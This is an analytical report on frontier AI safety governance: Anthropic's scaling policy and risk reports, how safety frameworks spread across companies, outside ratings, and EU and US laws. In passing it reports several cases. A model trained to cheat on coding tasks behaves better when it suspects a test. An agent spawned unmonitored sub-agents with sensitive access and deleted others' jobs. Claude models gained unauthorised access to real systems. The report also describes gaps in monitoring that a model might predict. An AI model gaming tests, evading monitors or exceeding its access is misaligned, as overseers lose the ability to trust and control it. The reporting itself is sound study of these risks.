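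The sabotage report was close to what the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic saved less work by relying on the survey than it might seem. Mowshowitz, who wrote "Yikes" about the survey in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic's system for deciding which protections a model needed had broken down, but that every other company's system was worse.

### What the 2026 policy changed

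On February 24, 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under the old version, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

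Anthropic now relies heavily on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other protections. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but not "hard commitments". A Risk Report describes what the models can do, which protections are in place and how much danger remains, and explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that danger. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and the public gets a version with some passages removed.

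Anthropic's main reason was that one company's restraint might not make the world safer. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The second reason directly concerns safety staff. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could have forced a ruinous delay. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled people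 about the risk. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company safety policies, treats his account as proof that companies should not judge themselves by their own rules. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that it had always paid too little attention to the harm its existing products could do.

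Karnofsky's argument has a drawback. If declaring a threshold crossed no longer triggers a pause, staff can be more candid because less depends on what they find. But a tester who thinks a model is dangerous can no longer tell an executive that the company has already promised to stop, which was her strongest argument. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on who reads the reports and what they can do about them. The 200 employees are probably the most important readers, since they know enough to spot a weak argument and many would be hard to replace.

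Anthropic kept some conditional promises to delay. They apply if the company has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if every competitor with such a model has strong protections. Neither condition holds in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation the company said it was preparing for. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause in some circumstances.

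The research threshold also kept changing, as the policy's own record of revisions shows.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it in two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Described the acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
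| April 2026 | Clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Specified that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

By July 2026, the threshold required either that a model be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI be a plausible cause of a doubling in the pace of progress. The survey was about replacing the most junior research staff, which is far easier than replacing all of them. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. That is believable, but each redefinition also gave the company another chance to move the threshold while its models were approaching it.

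### The August 2026 risk report

In its second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also raised its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering the gap in the contractors' filters. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

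Mowshowitz points out that these ratings have no strict definitions, and he would have been inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". Without a defined difference between "low" and "medium", no fact can show that either side is wrong. The officer's approval then rests on his authority in the company, not on a standard that other experts would recognise.

Anthropic found a better test of research ability than the survey. CoBench tests whether a model can find the underlying cause of problems from inside the company that people have already solved. It leaves out tasks that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, performed reliably. The newest internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is also a judgment, but now that it is public, readers can see how close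 each model comes to it and whether Anthropic changes it.

Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, but its safety staff may not be responsible for that decision. Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons, including that the model may be specialised for internal work or that releasing it might help competitors. Axios reports that Anthropic is not slowing development more broadly.

The report's admissions are stronger evidence of candour. In one incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that had access to very sensitive resources and were not monitored. Staff found out because one of the agents deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations with ceremonial structures to hide this kind of information. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, changed his mind because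 Anthropic disclosed so much that it could have withheld. Outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic left out anything worse.

### How far outsiders can check

The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Neither the officer nor the chief executive can stop the Trust from requesting a review at other times, but Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

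Anthropic has nevertheless voluntarily let METR review several of its reports. METR saw an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report for its assessment (METR, 2026). Such access is rare, and none of the ten AI alignment papers in Navaie's preliminary check cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim.

METR's independence had limits. During the survey review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, but METR says it wants to avoid this arrangement in future. The review took two months from the first exchange of documents to publication, and METR finished it long after Opus 4.6 had reached customers, so the review improved Anthropic's account of the decision but could not have changed it.

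About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy does not name METR or any other reviewer. It limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could check whether the officer received every required document, but not whether he drew the right conclusion. Such a review can expose policy–practice decoupling but would miss means–ends decoupling, which is the greater danger when the tests are inconclusive.

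### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Anthropic showed how this can happen by training an early version of Opus 4.8 to get the highest score by whatever means worked. The model often cheated on a set of programming tasks called ImpossibleCode. When the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that holding back was the way to do well on the test. The same change in the instructions had little effect on the model before this training.

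Testers who saw only the second set of results would have thought the model fairly honest. The experiment used a model that Anthropic had deliberately made worse, so it does not show how often ordinary models do this. But the results do mean that good behaviour in a test the model can recognise is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic argues that the problem only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them most when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is when staff most need the tests to work.

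Staff can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic believes it made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring through a training error. In an estimated 5.1% of the episodes used to train the model, the process that graded its answers also had access to its reasoning. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns higher grades.

Observing models in real use avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's automated monitors search records of internal use, and researchers read around 50 of the most worrying cases a week. The monitors do not cover everything, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps.

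Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much the pre-release tests could miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after being mistakenly left connected to the internet in an outside company's test environment. The British government's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which it had deliberately given a model internet access. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered the three incidents only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

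In a later analysis, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and planned an independent review with METR. The new tests should catch a repeat of these incidents, but future models may learn to recognise them too.

### Expert judgement or a convenient answer

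The best argument for giving experts discretion is that fixed rules had worked badly for Anthropic. Under the 2023 policy, staff had to test models every three months, and the company found that they were spending time running tests that they should have spent improving them. A rule that named particular tests would also have kept requiring them after they had saturated. In May 2025, experts chose the more cautious option when a result was uncertain, as OpenAI's staff did in 2026 when they classified Astra as Critical despite mixed evidence.

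Yet Anthropic treated its two uncertain results differently. When it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people make weapons, it applied the stronger protections. When its tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace junior researchers, it surveyed its staff and declared that the model had not crossed the threshold. The difference may have a good scientific basis, because employees who work with a model every day can see many of its failures as a researcher, whereas nobody can safely watch a novice use it to make a weapon. But the two decisions also differed in the burden a "yes" would have placed on Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

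Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to follow the spirit of its thresholds. He thinks the company will find a way around the rule if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, and will act anyway if a model is technically below one but plainly dangerous. This may produce sensible decisions as long as the people in charge are sensible, but a tester who disagrees with them has very little to appeal to.

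Anthropic also uses the policy to answer its critics. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives" before a possible IPO, a spokesperson pointed to its model testing and the policy. The policy can bring Anthropic legitimacy and still affect releases, as it did in 2025. But the more the company's reputation depends on the policy, the more awkward it becomes for the officer to announce that a model has failed.

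Anthropic could keep relying on expert judgement while making it harder to reach a convenient answer. In February 2026, five of the sixteen survey participants gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic does not seem to have decided beforehand whether that was too many. Before the next survey, the officer could write down how many "yes" answers would count as crossing the threshold and send that number to the Trust. Someone with no stake in the launch could then question all the participants, not just those who gave the unwelcome answer.

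## How safety frameworks and safety offices spread between companies

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, no other AI company had a similar document, but eighteen months later twelve companies had one. Anthropic had also created the office of Responsible Scaling Officer to go with the policy, and other companies were much slower to copy that.

### From one framework to twelve

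METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023 and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI published a trial version of its own three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

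The deadline seems to have worked, as METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve. The count was still twelve that December. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. The commitments were voluntary, so none of these companies faced a penalty.

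All twelve companies with frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments, though Magic and NVIDIA joined only after the summit. Not all of the twelve build the most powerful models. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, the South Korean internet company Naver and the coding start-up Magic are not among the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are among the nine, but they never signed the commitments and have published no framework. Whether a company had signed the commitments was therefore a better predictor of publication than how dangerous its models were.

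The signatories promised less about who would do the work. They agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to safety, but each company could choose which roles to assign.

### What Chinese developers promised

Chinese developers made a separate set of industry commitments in December 2024. In the July 2025 version, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, signatories promise to "designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety" and to set up specialised teams that assess risks. This is more specific than the Seoul text about who does the work. But Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which all signed, have not published their own frameworks, and one of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as generic.

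Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed both sets of commitments. It never published the framework it had promised at Seoul, but it told the institute that it has a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as users getting around a model's refusals. It also reported that it had held a full emergency drill in the previous year and has a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty rota. Alibaba Cloud divides its safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team.

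A company can therefore have a safety office without publishing a framework. It is less clear whether the December 2024 commitments influenced the decision to set up an office. The institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and a company that must answer to a regulator for what its chatbot says would need staff for that even without the commitments.

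### The same parts, different deciders

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks shows which parts most companies adopted. All twelve describe protections against misuse, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Only eight say when the company would halt development, and seven promise to test in a way that draws out a model's full ability.

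The companies' frameworks all cover accountability, but in very different ways. The table uses the texts that METR compared, except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which both issued new versions in April 2026.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of procedure, about once a year |
| OpenAI | Executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee, which can reverse decisions |
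| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | No audit described |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | An internal governance group; the board oversees compliance |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance | Internal audit and the board |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | A company-wide responsible-AI programme |
| G42 | Leadership, overseen by a four-person governance board | Yearly outside audit |
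| Naver | The board or its risk committee | A working group chooses which issues the board sees |
| Cohere | Chief scientist, on the chief executive's behalf | Customers may run their own tests |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named |

These arrangements would lead to very different arguments inside the companies. At Cohere, a worried tester has to convince the executive responsible for the science. At Naver, the tester first has to convince a working group, but the people who then decide are further from the product. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, put its general counsel and its head of technology risk on the governance board, so at least two of the four members are not responsible for launching a model.

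Anthropic's risk officer role has hardly spread to other companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for partial equivalents, and the other nine companies scored zero. Only G42 had a proper management committee for risk. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, a freedom METR lacked when it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey.

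### Copying, advice and shared careers

Some of the wording in safety frameworks looks like direct imitation. Anthropic made its officer responsible for "ensuring this policy is designed and implemented effectively". G42 seems to have adapted this wording for its governance board, which is responsible for "ensuring this Framework is designed appropriately and implemented effectively".

Microsoft's framework has the same four risk grades and the same cut-off for release as OpenAI's first framework. The matching cut-off and the companies' close partnership make coincidence less likely, although four-step scales are common in risk management. OpenAI dropped the method as flawed in April 2025, but Microsoft's framework still included it in December. Naver promised to test its models every three months, the same interval as in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic later found that this schedule wasted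 its testers' time. If Microsoft and Naver copied these rules, they also kept them after OpenAI and Anthropic had found them to be mistakes.

Companies also took advice from the same few organisations. On its *Published company policies* page, the nonprofit METR offers to help developers with their frameworks and links to examples it has written, which it calls illustrations and not recommendations. One of them, METR (2025), has a ready-made heading for defining who is responsible for risk. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and later rated it third of the twelve. SaferAI disclosed its involvement, but that score warrants some caution.

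In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, the large American developers' own body, described what the existing frameworks had in common. METR and the British government's AI Safety Institute did the same. A company writing its first framework could use any of these descriptions as a list of the headings outsiders expect. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft also appears to share detailed information about its protections with the Forum. It is not publicly known how far the Forum shaped any particular company's framework.

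The evidence that people spread the idea by changing jobs is weaker. DiMaggio and Powell would expect this in a small profession, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so the staff behind the first two frameworks partly shared a background. But the best-known later moves came too late to explain the spread. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026, when both companies already had frameworks. Nobody seems to have tracked such moves systematically.

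Companies have loosened their frameworks in similar ways too. OpenAI added its clause on less careful rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as starting to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Competition might have pushed all four companies in this direction without any imitation, but an executive can relax a rule more easily once a competitor with a good reputation for safety has done so.

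### What the outside ratings measure

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both publish scores, but SaferAI's are based only on the frameworks. Stelling and her colleagues checked each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A company scored zero for a practice it did not mention and 100% for one it described to the highest standard. Vague promises ("we may consider") scored lower than firm ones. The median company scored 18%.

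The Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts a much wider range of evidence: news reports, benchmark results, lawsuits, and companies' answers to a survey. The experts graded nine companies in six areas, weighting 37 indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored above a C+. The table shows the five companies that appear in both ratings.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | SaferAI, all criteria | SaferAI, governance only |
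|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 16% |

SaferAI scored the frameworks in force in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework. The other four companies the institute scored were Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

Ratings like these are useful for identifying omissions, because an outsider can see when a company has named no decision-maker, deleted a threshold, or released a model without the report it promised. Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, told Semafor that the companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans". Once the plans were written, others could compare them with each other and with later events.

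Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can score well in their rating for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an incompetent auditor. A careful company that publishes little will score badly. The Future of Life Institute has more information, but it has to assume that official reports are true and admits that it may undervalue a company's safety culture. Neither rating could show that an officer had refused a launch unless somebody made the refusal public.

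Ratings may also make companies more alike. The institute's advice to Google DeepMind includes appointing an executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing text on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. They hope the comparison will encourage companies to improve, but accept that it may also encourage promises made mainly for reputation. A company could get most of the way to 51% in a few weeks by editing its framework, without giving its safety staff any more say in decisions.

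### Google DeepMind and xAI

Documents are not a reliable guide to organisations. Google DeepMind and xAI are not especially similar, yet their overall SaferAI scores are only four percentage points apart, and xAI scored higher on governance. xAI also scored 50% on risk culture, the same as Anthropic.

Google DeepMind has safety councils, but it has become less clear about what they decide. Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, three bodies could approve the response when a model reached a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council was also supposed to review periodically how the company was carrying out the framework. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, the company can release a model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For a model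 over a threshold, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable.

The newer version covers more dangers, including manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute could not tell from it who makes the decision, or whether any internal body could halt a release against executives' wishes. The councils may well be doing the same work as before, but the current text no longer says whose approval a launch needs, so an employee who disagreed with one would be worse off.

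Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented every policy, process and safeguard its framework requires. Anthropic and Meta said only that they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said its work was still in progress. A framework with few specific duties is easier to implement in full, so Google DeepMind's answer doesn't show that it is the most diligent of the four. Google DeepMind also said it had made very minor training changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final tests and the release, and had left them out of the short public report on the model.

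xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. The final version of August 2025 dropped them but kept numerical limits on some benchmark results. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability, according to evidence that Stelling and colleagues cite. The release came without a model card, although xAI had committed to share such results. In the final version, xAI says that it assigns "risk owners" but does not name them. It also reserves the right to decide that the benefits of a release outweigh a bad benchmark result, without saying who would decide.

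In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. They based this on the company's August 2025 framework, because xAI had not answered that year's survey, for the first time since the index began. The finding therefore partly reflects xAI's lack of response, but it is consistent with the missing model card and the many sexualised images that users generated with Grok around the start of 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI scored 1.23 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Google DeepMind has since risen to 2.01, while xAI has fallen to 0.65. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

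Google DeepMind had set up named councils, absorbed Google's responsible-AI researchers in 2024, and built a record of safety research that the institute's reviewers credited, yet the frameworks alone would have put xAI slightly ahead of it on governance. This comparison has limits, because both companies scored so low on governance that a few sentences of text could reverse their order. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings, so the documents are some evidence. They seem to be most misleading about companies that wrote little down, since a company with a low score may have a working organisation or almost nothing.

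### Counting safety staff

In its survey, the institute asked companies how many people do this work. It told them to count full-time technical staff, include each person only once, and separate work on immediate product safety from longer-term research. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, the "10+" in its Safety Center.

OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three said how large they were. Google DeepMind's published answers list no safety teams, although it plainly employs safety researchers, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from xAI's silence.

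The answers also went out of date quickly. In spring 2026, OpenAI listed Preparedness first and named Johannes Heidecke as one of the two leaders of its safety research. By August, Heidecke was leaving and OpenAI was disputing a report that it had disbanded Preparedness.

There is no reliable public count of safety staff at any of the leading developers, and the partial figures companies have announced can't be compared. Microsoft's 400 people working on responsible AI included many part-timers, while the roughly 25 people left on OpenAI's Superalignment team were specialists in one research problem. Even a good count would be a poor measure of authority, since one officer with the right to refuse a launch might affect it more than a large team that can only advise.

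### Whether the practice is simply sensible

Companies may have written similar frameworks because the framework is a good idea. They face similar dangers, and a sensible company would, without copying anyone, test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, protect it from theft, and decide in advance what to do about a bad result. These practices are still sensible if a company copies them. Some companies also adapted the form to their own views. Cohere, for instance, left out the danger of models acting on their own because it considered the research on that danger immature, which suggests that it had thought about what to include.

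Most of the frameworks appeared around the deadline in the Seoul commitments, including some from companies well behind the leaders. This timing fits poorly with the idea that each company adopted a framework when its own models began to look dangerous. In that case, the dates should be spread out and roughly follow the models' abilities.

The companies' choices of what to adopt are also hard to explain by good sense alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is no stable scientific consensus on the subject and that frontier developers' practices are often out of line with established risk management. Capability thresholds are new, and nobody knows yet how well they work. A company looking for proven methods would probably have started with risk officers, risk committees and internal audits, which have a long history in banks and other industries. But governance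 is the area where the typical company is furthest behind the best available text. The median governance score is 20%, while a company that took the best from each of its peers would score 75%.

Few companies said who could stop a launch. This may be because tests and thresholds add work for the safety staff, while an officer with a right to refuse takes power from the executives who approve the document. Another possible explanation is that the large companies already have auditors and risk committees and saw no need to describe them again. That may be true of Microsoft, which refers to its existing internal audit, but it is less convincing for younger companies and does not explain why so few named who could stop a launch.

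Meta came closest to copying Anthropic's officer role, with its April 2026 framework. Its earlier framework left release decisions to an unnamed "leadership team". The new one assigns those decisions to the Chief AI Officer or a Director of Alignment and Risk, and promises the director sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources". Almost the same phrase appears in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so Meta may have been following regulators more than Anthropic.

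## Safety roles written into law in Europe and the United States

Meta's framework echoes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and finished in July 2025. The code sets out who inside a company should be responsible for the risks of its most advanced models, and what those people need to do the job. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that also cover a developer's internal organisation, but California's, at least, leaves most of the details to the company.

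### The three lines model and internal audit

The Code follows the three lines model, which most listed companies use and which is especially popular in finance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains how the model divides the work. The people who build and sell a product form the first line and remain responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk, security or compliance form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line and check whether everyone else's methods of managing risk work. They take no part in running the business and report to the board, not the chief executive.

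Schuett had already applied the whole model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The later article focuses on internal auditors because frontier developers did not seem to have any.

His main argument is that the board may not get accurate information, because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit can tell it whether the method behind that assessment is reliable. At Anthropic, for example, an internal auditor might have noticed that the February 2026 staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no", which METR noticed only after Anthropic had released the model.

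Auditors could also examine how testers choose which abilities to test for. They could sit in on discussions of the results, since the people developing a model often test it themselves and have reasons to play down bad news. By attending meetings and reading documents, they could find out whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditors, who do not answer to management.

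Schuett accepts that audits can delay launches, that executives find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better fraud prevention, but, as with bank risk officers, careful companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also tells developers that the first to set up internal audit would get most of the good publicity. That is a ceremonial reason, and he concedes in a footnote that being seen to have an audit may matter more to a company than the audit's substance.

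### What the European Code requires

Companies that sign the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, agree to assign four responsibilities. They can choose how to assign them, but the Code describes an arrangement that regulators will presume is good enough.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's suggested arrangement | Place in the three lines model |
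|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or another independent body | The board |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with internal auditors and outside help as appropriate | Third line |

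AI companies may find the condition on the monitoring executive the hardest to meet. Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Mia Glaese at OpenAI have both combined research with safety duties, which doesn't seem to fit the Code's suggested arrangement. A company in this position could give the monitoring to another executive, or try to persuade the Commission's AI Office that its own arrangement works as well.

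The Code also requires a company's leaders to make sure that the people with these responsibilities get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement might not have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, because that team did not manage the risks of current models, but a testing team short of chips could cite it. However, the Code sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so an executive can say that the present allocation is enough.

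Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists examples of what indicates such a culture, which are not separate duties. They include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about serious risks. The experts who led the drafting thought that legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for them.

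Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements. The requirements have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models or order recalls.

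The drafters expected the rules for the most advanced models to cover only 5 to 15 companies, but they still wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without enough experts, officials would struggle to judge whether an unusual arrangement makes risk staff independent.

### California makes a company's own rules binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much less specific about roles. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten subjects that a developer's published safety framework must cover, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law does not require a safety officer, a committee, or any separation between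 safety staff and research.

Developers must still comply with the framework they have written. If they don't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Every three months, they normally have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

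If a company promises in its framework that a particular officer will approve every launch, it would therefore break the law by launching without that approval. The law can make a strong internal role enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep such roles out of the framework and promise only "appropriate" governance, which is much harder to violate.

### Which employees California protects

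SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who meet its definition of a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

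Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger of this kind, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

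Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. A tester can therefore get a warning to the board even if the executive who overruled her wants to stop it.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) praises the internal channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but criticises the protection as a whole. One gap is the definition of a covered employee, which excludes an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger but isn't responsible for assessing it. This exclusion matters because few rules govern AI. California's general labour law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but SB 53's special protection for reporting a danger that breaks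 no rule would not apply.

The definition depends on what people do, not on their title, so safety staff would keep their protection if the company renamed or broke up their team but left their work the same. If the company moved them to product work, they could lose protection for anything they noticed later.

The list of people who may receive a protected report also omits journalists and outside evaluators. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The article doesn't describe the information, so we can't tell from it whether the law protected the researchers. But an employee who wants an outsider to see a worrying test result has a stronger claim to legal protection if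 they send it to the attorney general rather than to an evaluator.

### New York, Illinois and outside audits

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, both take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two states' laws but added yearly independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says all three state laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models.

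| Rules | In force | Outside audit of compliance | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | "As appropriate" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
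| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A first fine for OpenAI would be less than twice the annual salary it advertised for a Head of Preparedness. Bad publicity may worry executives more. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

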